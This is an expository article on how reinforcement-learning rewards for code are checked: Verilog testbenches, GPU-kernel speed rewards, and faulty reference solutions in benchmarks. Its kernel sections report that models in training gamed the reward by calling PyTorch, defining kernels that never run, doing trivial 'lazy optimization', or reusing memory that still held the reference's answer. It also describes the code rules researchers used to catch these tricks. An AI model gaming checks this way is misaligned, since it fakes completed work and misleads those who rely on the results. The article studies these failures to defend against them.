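Engineers describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog, and a simulator computes how the circuit would behave. In a *combinational* circuit, the outputs depend only on the current inputs. A *sequential* circuit also has memory, which normally changes when a clock signal rises or falls. A reset signal returns that memory to a known state. A *testbench* is the code that supplies the circuit's inputs and checks its outputs.

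Clocks and resets need special treatment. If a testbench holds the reset on for the whole simulation, the circuit never leaves its starting state, and two very different circuits can produce the same outputs.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, built a testbench generator that handles this automatically and used it to train a model called CodeV-R1. It works in three steps:

1. The Yosys tool reads the reference circuit and lists its inputs and outputs. It also finds the clock and any reset, including whether the reset takes effect immediately or waits for the clock.
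2. The system feeds the same random inputs to both circuits. A combinational circuit gets 100 sequences of 1,000 inputs. A sequential circuit gets 100 sequences of 1,000 clock changes (500 full cycles), each starting with a proper reset, and then another 100 in which resets arrive at random.
3. The system compares the outputs after every step, which makes 200,000 comparisons for a typical sequential circuit. The candidate earns 1 if there are no mismatches and its answer has the right format, and 0 otherwise.

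With 32 simulations in parallel, this takes about a fifteenth of a second per candidate.

The 200,000 comparisons are much weaker evidence than 200,000 independent tests, because each step starts from the state the previous one left. Suppose a circuit counts clock cycles and should return to zero after 1,000. No simulation lasts more than 500 cycles, so a candidate that never returns to zero passes every time, however often the system draws fresh inputs. Or suppose a circuit must raise a signal after receiving 20 particular bits in a row. That pattern has only about a 5% chance of appearing anywhere in the sequences without random resets.

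### How many faulty circuits get through

Zhu and colleagues compared their generator with testbenches written by the language model DeepSeek-V3. They first checked each reference circuit against itself, which should always pass. Their generator wrongly failed 0.3% of the circuits, because of simulator problems and the way it randomised inputs, while DeepSeek-V3's testbenches failed 7.6%. They then had DeepSeek-V3 insert subtle errors into sequential circuits. Their generator caught 65% of these errors, and DeepSeek-V3's testbenches caught 40%.

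Neither result directly gives an error rate for the reward. A correct circuit with a different design may fail more often than an exact copy, for example if it behaves differently from the reference in a situation the task doesn't specify. Some of the inserted errors may not have changed the circuit's behaviour, in which case no testbench could have caught them. Even so, 35% is a large share of errors to miss after so many comparisons.

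More varied inputs can help. In *Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation*, Huang, Kao and colleagues (2026) separate a circuit's control inputs, such as "enable" and "load", from its data inputs. They try every combination of control inputs, with random data for each. They also change inputs in the middle of a clock cycle and check the outputs then, because some outputs respond immediately and a testbench that checks only at clock edges would miss their errors.

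To test this, they had a language model write about ten correct and ten incorrect versions of the reference for each of 156 problems, 3,046 circuits in all. Their structured testbenches classified 97.5% of the circuits correctly, compared with 90.6% for testbenches that a language model wrote and revised up to five times. In 193 of the 236 cases where only the language model's testbench was wrong, it had passed a faulty circuit. Generating a structured testbench took 0.13 seconds, compared with 92 seconds for the language model.

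Random inputs still fail to fully test circuits with many steps. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a circuit with 15 states must recognise a 15-bit sequence, and random inputs never reached the last four states. Their alternative method extracts a map of the states from the code and works out which inputs lead from each state to the next. It covered all 30 transitions. They didn't need this method for the 156 problems, whose circuits mostly have few states.

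They also found a fault in VerilogEval, a widely used benchmark for circuit-writing models. Its testbenches changed the inputs and checked the outputs on the same clock edge, in no guaranteed order. The checker could therefore compare a candidate's response to the new input with the reference's response to the old one, and fail a correct circuit. Adding a short delay before each input change fixed the fault.

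### Training CodeV-R1

CodeV-R1's training data started as about 150,000 pieces of Verilog from GitHub. DeepSeek-V3 described each one in words, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a new circuit from the description. Zhu and colleagues kept a problem for reinforcement learning only if the testbench found the new circuit equivalent to the original. This "round trip" removes many problems with wrong or overly vague descriptions, because DeepSeek-R1 would probably write a circuit that behaves differently. Zhu and colleagues also removed problems that were too easy, which left about 3,100.

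Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 87,000 of DeepSeek-R1's answers, then trained it for 300 steps with a version of DAPO. The table gives pass@1 on VerilogEval and on RTLLM, another circuit benchmark.

| Benchmark | Base model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTLLM v1.1 | 32.2% | 57.4% | 72.9% |
| RTLLM v2 | 36.1% | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| VerilogEval v2, from a specification | 31.3% | 65.2% | 68.8% |
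| VerilogEval v2, code completion | 30.5% | 65.5% | 69.9% |
| VerilogEval v1, machine-written descriptions | 60.2% | 76.2% | 76.5% |

Reinforcement learning raised every score in the table, by 0.3 to 15.5 points. On RTLLM v1.1, the model scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 (64.8%), whose answers it had learned from. Zhu and colleagues sampled from the fine-tuned model at a temperature of 0.6 and from the final model at 1.0, so the two models' scores aren't perfectly comparable. The higher temperature probably didn't inflate the gain, because it makes answers more varied and usually a little less accurate.

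Huang and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning is worth the trouble. They fine-tuned CodeV-R1's base model, without reinforcement learning, on 43,000 answers that had passed their own testbenches, and evaluated both models on three benchmarks. CodeV-R1 scored 2.1 to 4.9 points higher in pass@1, though their model scored higher on two of the three in pass@10. This is a fair challenge, but the two models learned from different teachers and different problems. Comparing CodeV-R1 before and after reinforcement learning gives better evidence of what the reward contributed.

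#### Training on unverified references

Zhu and colleagues also trained a model without the round-trip check. They used DeepSeek-R1's circuits as references for about 14,000 problems, without confirming that the circuits matched the originals. They started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same settings, but reward stayed notably lower throughout training than with the verified references. They conclude that accurate references are critical.

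That may be true, but a lower training reward doesn't show it, because each run measured reward against its own references. Suppose a model writes a correct circuit 60% of the time. Its average reward is 0.60 if every reference is right, but 0.42 if 30% of the references are wrong and reject its correct circuits.

The problems also differed. The verified set contains only problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved, so the larger set probably includes harder and vaguer ones, on which a model would earn less reward even with perfect references. Researchers would have to test both trained models on the same benchmark to find out whether the unverified references produced a worse model, but the main text gives only reward and response length for these runs. A fair test would also use the same number of problems, of similar difficulty, in both runs.

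#### Learning from the correct part of a faulty circuit

A circuit often has several outputs, and a faulty candidate may get some of them right. *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) compares each output separately with the reference's on random inputs, and counts it as correct only if it matches every time. It then traces which lines of Verilog produce each correct output.

The model is trained with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. In each pair, one circuit gets a particular output right and the other gets it wrong. Training uses only the lines in each circuit that produce that output.

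This method reinforces only the correct parts of a program, whereas the partial credit used in translation also reinforces the program's mistakes. It suits Verilog because different outputs often depend on separate pieces of code, while in an ordinary program one wrong line tends to affect everything after it. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.6% on RTLLM v1.1.

### Paying for a faster kernel

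A GPU *kernel* is a program that runs on a graphics processor, usually as thousands of threads at once. Neural networks spend most of their time in kernels, and most developers use ready-made ones through a library such as PyTorch. Suppose a network multiplies two matrices and then replaces every negative number in the result with zero. PyTorch normally runs one kernel for each step, so it writes the intermediate result to memory and reads it back. A custom kernel can save time by doing both steps at once, without that write and read.

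KernelBench, the main benchmark in this field, tests whether a model can write a faster version of a PyTorch program that produces the same outputs. Level 1 has single operations, Level 2 has short sequences of operations that a kernel could combine, and Level 3 has larger parts of networks. The test runs both programs on random inputs, compares their outputs within a tolerance, and times them, so the original program is the reference for both correctness and speed.

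Three training systems turn these measurements into a reward. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, train a model to write kernels in CUDA. If $T_{\text{ref}}$ and $T_{\text{cand}}$ are the running times of the reference and the candidate, a correct kernel earns

$$0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{ref}}}{T_{\text{cand}}},$$

and an incorrect one earns nothing. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DR. KERNEL*, use Triton, a simpler language for GPU programs, and pay a correct kernel

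$$1 + \min\left(\frac{T_{\text{ref}}}{T_{\text{cand}}},\, 3\right).$$

The cap limits the damage from a faulty timing that makes a kernel look 50 times as fast as it is. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, pay extra only for kernels that beat PyTorch, and give some credit for partly correct ones. If $q$ is the share of random tests a kernel passes and $v$ is its speedup, the reward is

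$$\begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the kernel fails to run, breaks the rules or has } q = 0, \\ -0.5 + 0.5q & \text{if } 0 < q < 1, \\ 1 + \lambda \min(\max(v - 1, 0),\, v_{\max}) & \text{if } q = 1, \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much speed counts and $v_{\max}$ caps the bonus.

| Candidate | Kevin | Dr. Kernel | MusaCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on one test in five | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Correct, half as fast as PyTorch | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1 |
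| Correct, same speed | 1.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct, twice as fast | 2.3 | 3 | 1 + λ, unless capped |

MusaCoder's gap between −0.1 and 1 helps separate correct programs from nearly correct ones. The translation example had one correct program, three that pass 80% of the tests and four that pass 40%. Under GRPO's formula, MusaCoder's rewards give these programs advantages of about 2.58, −0.09 and −0.58, respectively. The programs that pass 80% had a positive advantage when the reward was the share of matches, but now theirs is slightly negative. In a group with no correct program, those that pass more tests still get higher rewards.

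Baronio and colleagues found that training depended on the balance between rewards for correctness and speed. With a correctness reward of 1 instead of 0.3, the model focused on producing correct kernels and did little to make them faster. With no correctness reward, the total reward stopped rising. When they also rewarded code that merely compiled or ran, the model began producing kernels that compiled but gave wrong answers.

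Liu and colleagues run only one kernel on a GPU at a time to keep the timings reliable, and they run each in a separate process so that a crash doesn't stop training. Baronio and colleagues enlarged many of KernelBench's inputs because the fixed overhead of starting a kernel took up much of the measured time on small arrays.

### Several attempts with feedback

All three systems let the model revise its kernel after seeing error messages and timings. Baronio and colleagues also reward each attempt for later ones, adding to its own score 0.4 times the next attempt's score, 0.16 times the one after that, and so on. A first kernel that fails to compile therefore earns 0.52 if it leads to a correct second kernel that scores 1.3.

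The researchers trained Kevin from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on 180 KernelBench tasks. On 100 other tasks, they let each model make 16 separate series of eight attempts. Training raised the share of tasks with at least one correct kernel from 56% to 82%. The average speed of the fastest correct kernel, with failed tasks counted as zero, rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times PyTorch's.

These are the best results from 128 kernels per task. For an average series of eight, correctness rose from 11% to 46% and the speedup from 0.08 to 0.40, so most series didn't produce a kernel faster than PyTorch. A model trained with the same reward but only one attempt at a time also reached 82% correctness, with a speedup of 0.85. Learning to use feedback seems to have helped with speed more than with correctness.

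Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on 8,000 series of attempts by GPT-5, then trained them with up to three attempts per task. The table shows the share of Level 2 kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, and the share that were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast. The last two columns use `torch.compile` as the baseline instead. This is PyTorch's optimiser, which already combines many operations.

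| Model | As fast as PyTorch | 1.2 times as fast | As fast as `torch.compile` | 1.2 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, fine-tuned only | 8.8% | 5.6% | | |
| Dr. Kernel-8B | 46.0% | 20.0% | 20.6% | 0.8% |
| Dr. Kernel-14B | 49.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 28.6% | 22.1% | 3.6% |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved a 14-billion-parameter model, bringing it close to GPT-5, a leading model of 2025. But about nine in ten of the kernels that beat ordinary PyTorch by 20% did not beat the optimised version of PyTorch by that margin.

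Kernel tasks are so hard that every candidate in a group often fails, leaving the model nothing to learn from. MusaCoder turns such a group into a repair task, in which the model sees the failed code and the error and tries again. Cheng and colleagues report that their 27-billion-parameter model beat Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on KernelBench in both correctness and speed.

### Agreeing by reusing the reference

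CodeV-R1 writes a circuit from a written description without seeing the reference. A kernel-writing model, however, receives the reference in its prompt, and the computer that tests its code has PyTorch installed. The generated code can therefore pass by calling PyTorch instead of implementing the computation itself. Its outputs match on every input because the reference's own code produced them, so testing it on more or different inputs won't reveal the problem.

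All three kernel papers describe this problem. Some candidates call PyTorch to do the task, some fall back on PyTorch if their own kernel fails, and some contain a custom kernel that never runs. KernelBench's test program had a related fault. It could give a candidate memory that still held the reference's answer, so a kernel that computed only part of the result could pass. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the candidate before the reference.

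Rewarding speed encourages the shortcut. Under Kevin's formula, a program that calls PyTorch to do the work runs at PyTorch's speed and gets a reward of 1.3, while a correct kernel that does the work itself at half that speed gets 0.8. If the model can't yet write correct kernels, the shortcut may be the only thing that gets a reward. When one program in a group of 16 uses it and the rest get nothing, that program has an advantage of about 3.9, and training strongly reinforces it. Baronio and colleagues saw this often with a 7-billion-parameter model, which was one reason they switched to a stronger one.

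Comparing outputs can't solve this, so the reward also needs a rule about how the program produces its result.

#### Rules about the text of the program

Baronio and colleagues search the candidate's code and give no reward if it contains PyTorch's ready-made neural-network operations or certain constructs that the model had used to fall back on them. Such rules are easy to apply, but they can reject legitimate programs that use the same constructs for another purpose, and they catch only tricks that somebody has already noticed.

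A rule that code must contain something is even easier to satisfy. AutoTriton, a 2025 system, gave no reward to code without the marker that identifies a Triton kernel. Liu and colleagues tested the released model and found that about 10% of its Level 1 programs still cheated, for example by defining a kernel and never using it.

#### Rules about what runs

Liu and colleagues instead record which Triton kernels run, and mark the candidate incorrect if none does. They check this in both of PyTorch's modes for running a network, because some candidates skipped their kernel in one of them.

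They trained one model with this check and one without, and applied the check to both when evaluating them. The model trained without it stopped improving after about 50 steps, while the other kept improving. As the 14-billion-parameter model trained with the check, the share of cheating programs on Level 2 fell from about 20% to 3%. On Level 1, the trained model cheated in 1.7% of cases. But the same check supplied the reward and counted the cheating, so these figures leave out any trick it doesn't detect.

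A candidate can satisfy this rule by writing a kernel for some trivial step and leaving the rest to PyTorch. Liu and colleagues call this *lazy optimization*. In one example, the kernel the model wrote took well under 1% of the GPU time, so the program was correct and followed the rules but gained almost no speed.

The researchers responded by adding a term to the reward equal to the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels. They also discarded all training examples in which this share was below 30%, kept all those above 40%, and kept only some of those in between. The proportion of kernels that were at least 20% faster than PyTorch had stopped rising after about 100 training steps, and together these changes raised it substantially.

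Paying for a larger share of the running time might seem to reward slow kernels. It mostly doesn't, because the speed payment outweighs it. Let $T_{\text{own}}$ be the time spent in the model's own kernels and $T_{\text{rest}}$ the time spent in everything else. If all the time counts as GPU time and the speedup is below the cap, the two payments add up to

$$\frac{T_{\text{ref}} + T_{\text{own}}}{T_{\text{rest}} + T_{\text{own}}}.$$

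As long as the remaining PyTorch work takes less time than the whole reference did, this fraction is above 1, and increasing $T_{\text{own}}$ brings it closer to 1, so a slower kernel gets a lower reward. Above the cap of 3, slowing the kernel no longer lowers the reward, but few kernels are that fast.

#### A list of permitted operations

MusaCoder has the strictest rule. After a candidate passes the random tests, the system records every PyTorch operation the candidate uses and checks each one against a list of permitted operations. The list covers housekeeping, such as creating an array, copying memory or changing an array's shape. Any other PyTorch operation, such as a matrix multiplication, disqualifies the candidate. The reward for a disqualified candidate is zero in the paper's text but −1 in its formula. The system also checks unusually large speedups before rewarding them.

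A list of permitted operations is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it rejects any new trick that relies on an unlisted PyTorch operation. But it also forbids some sensible programs. Liu and colleagues found that their models struggled to write convolutions, a common operation in image processing, as fast as the highly tuned versions in Nvidia's library. Their best programs kept the library's convolution and combined the steps around it. MusaCoder would disqualify those programs, even if they were the fastest available. This restriction makes sense for Cheng and colleagues, who work for the chip maker Moore Threads and want kernels for hardware with less mature software. A developer who only wants a faster program on an Nvidia GPU would probably be better off with Liu and colleagues' rule.

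## When the reference is wrong

Suppose the reference program gives a wrong output on 2% of the inputs that the generator draws. A correct candidate disagrees with it on exactly those inputs, so the probability that they agree on all of 100 drawn inputs is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. With 20 inputs the probability is 67%, and with 1,000 it is almost zero. Adding inputs normally makes the reward more accurate, but here it mostly makes a correct program less likely to be rewarded.

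A stored list of 100 tests has an 87% chance of containing at least one wrong output. If it does, a correct program never earns the reward, however often the task comes up. If the tests use fresh inputs each time, a correct program earns the reward about 13% of the time. A candidate that makes the same mistake as the reference always passes in both cases.

The effect on training depends on the other programs in the group. Take eight candidates tested on one shared draw of 100 inputs, two of which trigger the reference's mistake. Some candidates are correct, and some have an unrelated bug that leaves them matching on 80 inputs. GRPO gives them these advantages:

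| Group | Reward | Shares the mistake | Correct | Unrelated bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, 5 with the bug | All or nothing | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 shares the mistake, 3 correct, 4 with the bug | All or nothing | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1 shares the mistake, 3 correct, 4 with the bug | Share of matches | 1.16 | 0.94 | −1.00 |
| 1 shares the mistake, 7 correct | Share of matches | 2.65 | −0.38 | |

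In the first group, every candidate fails, so the model learns nothing from the task. These failures lower the average reward, which may be the only effect CodeV-R1's developers saw when they trained on unverified circuits. In the second group, only the program that repeats the reference's mistake earns a reward, so training pushes the model away from the correct answer.

Partial credit helps at first. In the third group, the correct programs score 0.98 and training reinforces them, though slightly less than the program that shares the reference's mistake. But as the model improves, programs with unrelated bugs disappear and groups start to look like the last row, where the scores are 1.00 and 0.98. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so that gap produces the same advantages as an all-or-nothing reward.

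### Mistakes a model could reproduce

Training can only reinforce a mistake that the model actually writes. If the model has a 1% chance of writing it in each program, the mistake appears in about 8% of groups of eight programs, and there is a 55% chance that it appears in at least one of ten such groups. When the mistake does appear, it receives a large advantage. If the model never makes the mistake, it loses some useful training, but the mistake can't spread.

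Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, describe three faulty programs that the contest site AtCoder had accepted. (They are a different group from the one behind VeriContest.) A dataset builder could easily have picked any of the three as a reference:

- One program counts a value that the problem statement excludes, so it prints 3 for the input 3 when the answer is 2. Anyone who overlooks the same exclusion will get the same wrong output.
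- Another looks for repeated pieces of a string using a table. It forgets to update its running maximum in the table's first row, and prints 0 for "aa" instead of 1. A candidate would probably have to lay out its table in the same way to make this mistake.
- The last one writes past the end of an array and crashes on a legal input. It leaves no output to match, so a sensible system drops the test.

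Misreadings and forgotten special cases seem the most dangerous errors, because two programs can contain the same ones without sharing any code. A model could also make, on its own, the mistake in the reference for Zhang's exercise on runs of capital letters.

A model can also pick up the mistake from its prompt. Translation models read the source program and may even be expected to keep its bugs. In other datasets, a language model describes existing code in words, and that description becomes the task. Liang and colleagues point out that if the code is buggy, the description still derives from buggy code, even if the model given the task never sees that code. If the description includes the bug, a model that follows it will reproduce the bug and earn the reward.

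### How often references are wrong

Published error rates measure different things, partly because references come from different sources. Some are written by hand for a benchmark. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) note in *CodeAssay* that the EvalPlus project found 18 defects in the reference material of HumanEval, a benchmark developers had been using to compare models. The defects affected 11% of its problems.

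CodeAssay is a newer benchmark of 185 Python tasks, and its authors audited it before release. For each task, an author who hadn't written it tried to find faults in the reference solution, looked for behaviour missing from the description, and tried to build inputs that would break the tests. The detailed records cover the first 138 tasks. Seven references failed or contradicted their own tests, and 28 tasks had tests that required unstated behaviour. In 59 tasks, the tests accepted a wrong program written by the auditor. At least one defect turned up in 87 of the 138 tasks, although the same team had written them with some care.

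Contest datasets take their references from accepted submissions. He et al. tried to build tests for about 32,500 problems and succeeded for 81.9% of them. For 6.62% of the problems, every available "accepted" solution was wrong. For another 5.85%, consensus filtering removed all the outputs, and 3.72% had no valid inputs. The 5.85% isn't purely a count of faulty references, since correct solutions can also disagree.

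Xie and colleagues looked directly for faults in accepted submissions. For each AtCoder problem, they gave a coding agent the statement and one accepted solution, and asked for up to 50 test inputs that would catch any subtly wrong program. The agent never saw the submissions under audit or the site's official tests. The researchers then ran 20,375 accepted C++ submissions, up to 200 per problem, on these inputs and compared the outputs with a majority vote of eight accepted solutions. They checked the disagreements and confirmed that 589 submissions were faulty. These came from 74 of the 106 problems, and most had separate mistakes rather than being copies of a few programs.

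The remaining source is language models. In *Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models called X-Coder on contest tasks, solutions and tests that were all machine-made. People checked a random sample of 150 fine-tuning tasks and judged 12.7% of the chosen solutions and 12.7% of the expected outputs to be wrong.

| Collection | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Problems with defective reference material | 11% |
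| CodeAssay, before repair | Tasks whose reference failed or contradicted its tests | 5.1% |
| HardTests, before filtering | Problems with only wrong accepted solutions | 6.6% |
| AtCoder | Accepted submissions that one agent's inputs exposed as faulty | 2.9% |
| X-Coder | Chosen solutions that people judged wrong | 12.7% |

The AtCoder rate is a minimum for the submissions tested. Four other agents, built on different models, found more faults, which brought the combined total to 906 submissions, or 4.4%. The X-Coder rate comes from a sample of only 150, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 19%. Fifteen of the 150 tasks were also not well defined, which may account for many of the wrong solutions.

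The 2% in the opening example was the share of *inputs* on which one reference is wrong, so none of these figures corresponds to it. A faulty AtCoder submission had passed every official test, so it probably fails only on unusual inputs, which a plain random generator might never produce. Inputs aimed at flawed programs are much more likely to trigger such failures. The targeted inputs that raised precision in HardTests can therefore also expose the reference's mistakes, and whenever they do, a correct candidate may lose its reward.

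CodeAssay gives some idea of how such faults affect verdicts. Siddeeq and colleagues graded 1,890 model-written programs with the tests from before and after the audit. The verdict changed for 170 programs, or 9.0%. Of these, 83 passed the old tests and failed the new ones, and 87 did the opposite. The average pass rate barely moved, from 91.0% to 91.2%, but the gap between the best and worst models doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the old tests, because the models had worked from the repaired task descriptions.

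### Asking several references

One remedy is to run several references and take a vote. If each is wrong on 5% of inputs and their mistakes are independent, two references are both wrong on 0.25% of inputs, and a majority of nine is wrong on about 0.003%.

But some inputs are harder than others. Suppose the same 5% average arises because a tenth of the inputs contain a trap, and half of all programmers fall into it and produce the same wrong output. The programmers may never have met, but their programs still fail together:

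| | Independent mistakes | Mistakes only on trap inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One reference is wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Two references are both wrong | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| A majority of three is wrong | 0.7% | 5% |
| A majority of nine is wrong | 0.003% | 5% |

On a trap input, the vote is right half the time, however many references there are. If 60% of programmers fell into the trap, adding references would make the vote wrong more often.

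N-version programming relies on separate authors making different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

The AtCoder audit ran into the same difficulty. Before the final checks, Xie and colleagues had 729 submissions that reproducibly disagreed with the vote of eight references. They compared the disputed outputs with those of a larger pool of accepted submissions, and withdrew 125 of the 729 because the pool's outputs supported the submission over the references. Of these, 123 came from a single problem, where the vote of the eight references gave the wrong answer. The eight weren't copies of one another, since the researchers had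 already removed near-duplicates. If this vote had determined the training reward on those inputs, 123 programs that appear to be correct would not have received it.

This was one problem out of 106, so a vote of eight is usually right. Xie and colleagues also found that a single reference would have confirmed only 92.5% of the 589 faulty submissions, while three confirmed them all, and they conclude that eight is more than necessary. That may be too optimistic, because the 589 are cases in which the vote of eight had already been checked and upheld, so they can't show how often three references, or eight, share a mistake that nobody noticed.

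### Mistakes that models share

The independence assumption is especially doubtful when language models write the references. Different models train on much of the same code, and solutions sampled from one model reflect the same learned patterns.

Xie and colleagues have some direct evidence on this from a second experiment, on 41 Codeforces problems published between March and June 2026. The expected outputs came from three accepted human solutions. To check those outputs, the researchers held a vote on 1,795 inputs among model-written programs that had passed the public examples. For 15 inputs, more programs agreed on another output than on the human one. As far as the researchers could establish, the human output was right every time. A brute-force program confirmed it for 13 of the inputs, all from one problem, and the other two were too large to check that way.

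Fifteen errors out of 1,795 is under 1%, but they fell on just two problems. On those problems, a reward based on the panel's vote would have rewarded the wrong programs instead of the correct ones. The panel contained programs from several models, so one model's quirks can't explain the shared mistakes.

Models can also make the same mistakes as people. When Xie and colleagues had a language model write fresh solutions to re-check the AtCoder findings, its program for one problem was based on the same misreading of the statement as the faulty submissions, which the model had never seen. A separate brute-force check caught the error.

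X-Coder's method is more exposed to such mistakes. For each input, Wu and colleagues ran solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model and took the most common output as correct. They then chose the solution that agreed best with those outputs, giving more weight to difficult inputs, and confirmed the choice on a held-out half of the tests. But the held-out outputs came from the same vote, so if most of the solutions misread the problem in the same way, both halves of the tests will contain the error and the check will favour a solution that makes it.

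When Wu and colleagues tried the voting method on the TACO dataset with eight solutions per problem, 94.7% of the outputs were right. Unfortunately, the remaining errors are likely to be mistakes that the model in training also makes, because a wrong output can win the vote only if several model-written programs produce it. X-Coder's reward is the share of tests passed, which puts it in the last two rows of the table of advantages. Reinforcement learning nevertheless raised the 14-billion-parameter model from 64.2% to 67.5% on LiveCodeBench. Errors at this rate evidently don't prevent learning, but we can't tell from this result how much better the model would have become with correct outputs.

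We don't yet know whether references from a single model family share more mistakes than references from several. Neither study compares the two, and Xu and colleagues' single-model vote can't answer the question because its results don't separate shared mistakes from weak inputs. Mixing families and including at least one human solution both seem sensible, though the Codeforces results suggest that mixing families won't be enough on its own.

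### Proving agreement with a faulty reference

Formal proof removes the uncertainty of testing only a sample of inputs, but it does not fix a faulty reference, as an audit of CLEVER shows. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 problems, adapted from HumanEval, for models that write programs and proofs in the Lean language. Its references are *specifications*, logical statements of what a program must do. The model reads a description in English, writes its own specification and proves it equivalent to the reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that it meets the reference specification.

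In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on the CLEVER benchmark. They concluded that 80 of its 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. They sent every finding to the benchmark's creators, who accepted them all.

Many of the faults are slips in translating English into logic. In 15 problems, the specification has "P and Q" where it should have "if P, then Q". For example, "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest element" might become "the list isn't empty, and the result is its largest element". No program can satisfy the second version when given an empty list.

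A fault that makes the specification too strict, like this one, at least tends to block the proof, while a fault that leaves out a requirement does not. The three agents proved programs correct on 34, 33 and 24 of the 81 flawed entries, which include one problem with a faulty helper function. Claude did so on 13 of the 17 entries whose fault weakened the specification, but on only 21 of the other 64. The proofs were valid, but the specifications that the programs met didn't match what their writers intended.

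The equivalence proofs had a further weakness. Write $P(f,x)$ for "program $f$ behaves as specification $P$ requires on input $x$". CLEVER asks for a proof that

$$\text{for every } f: \quad \big(\forall x\; P(f,x)\big) \leftrightarrow \big(\forall x\; Q(f,x)\big).$$

Suppose that no program can satisfy $P$ on the empty list, and none can satisfy $Q$ there either. Then both sides are false for every $f$, so the theorem holds even if $P$ requires the largest element of a list and $Q$ requires the smallest. Claude proved two such empty equivalences. The few other equivalences that the agents proved on flawed entries either relied on the same faulty helper or repeated the reference's mistake. In one of these, GPT-5.4 had made that mistake without having seen the reference. Using the proof check as the reward would have rewarded that mistake.

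Correct work also went unrewarded. Over several attempts, Claude wrote a valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems but could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference. The agents judged which specifications were valid, and Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's. Some specifications were rejected even though the reference was sound. For 13 problems, the English description allowed more than one reading, and none of Claude's specifications followed the same reading as the reference.

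### Repairs and what they cost

A brute-force reference tries every possibility and keeps the right one. To find the longest run of capital letters, for example, it would check every stretch of the string. Such a program is short and leaves little room for mistakes, so it is useful for settling disagreements between faster programs. But it finishes only on small inputs, which rarely trigger faults such as integer overflow. A language model labelled 62 of the 589 faulty AtCoder submissions as integer overflows, though the labels are rough, as a second model agreed with them less than half the time. It is most practical to check the fast reference against a brute-force one on thousands of small inputs before training, then use the fast one for the reward. This check will miss faults that appear only on large inputs, and it will also miss a misreading of the task if the same person or model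 wrote both programs.

Another option is to check properties that the task states, which requires no reference output. For example, a sorted list must be in order and contain the same elements as the input. Many tasks can't be checked so easily. If a puzzle asks for the fewest moves, a program can confirm that the candidate's moves work, but not that they are the fewest possible. Somebody also has to write the properties as code, and may make mistakes. Sosso and colleagues found faulty specifications in 80 CLEVER entries. Earlier work they cite, which used generated test cases to look for such faults, flagged only 18.

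Human review can catch misreadings and vague descriptions, which automatic checks tend to miss. CodeAssay's repairs came from human review, and the auditors had to give up on only three of the first 138 tasks. But at 20 minutes per task, reviewing all 26,600 problems in HardTests would take nearly 9,000 hours. Checking a random sample, as Wu and colleagues did, estimates the error rate but leaves errors outside the sample unrepaired.

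Reviewing only disputed cases is more efficient. One of the AtCoder auditors checked 203 of the 906 faulty submissions and overturned none, so the share wrongly flagged is probably below 2%. Any such review should start by checking that the inputs are legal. Across the five agents, the validators excluded 1,094 other flagged submissions because every input that appeared to break them violated the task's constraints.

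The simplest fix is to drop every input on which the references disagree, but like consensus filtering, this tends to discard the difficult inputs. In the trap-input example, all eight references agree on a trap only once in 128 times, and half of those agreements are on the wrong answer. Dropping disagreements therefore removes nearly all the wrong reference outputs, but it also removes nearly all the traps, so a candidate that fails only on traps now receives the reward.

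Dropping whole tasks has a similar drawback. Wu and colleagues removed about 36.9% of their tasks because GPT-5 never solved them, reasoning that such tasks are probably ambiguous or incomplete, but some were presumably just hard. The filter also keeps any task on which GPT-5 makes the same mistake as the reference.

A repair can make the tests worse if it treats a doubtful verdict as settled. Xie and colleagues object that some of the accepted solutions used to guide the CodeContests-O revisions may be faulty. A test that correctly exposes a faulty solution then counts as an error, and the revision process may change or remove it.

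If many candidates produce the same output for an input during training and the reference produces a different one, the task is worth checking. This warning sign takes almost no extra work to obtain. The system shouldn't automatically replace the reference's output with the majority's. A large pool of human submissions was right about 123 programs when it disagreed with eight references on AtCoder, but a panel of model-written programs was wrong all 15 times it outvoted three human references on Codeforces. It is safer to set the task aside until a brute-force program or a person has determined which output is correct.
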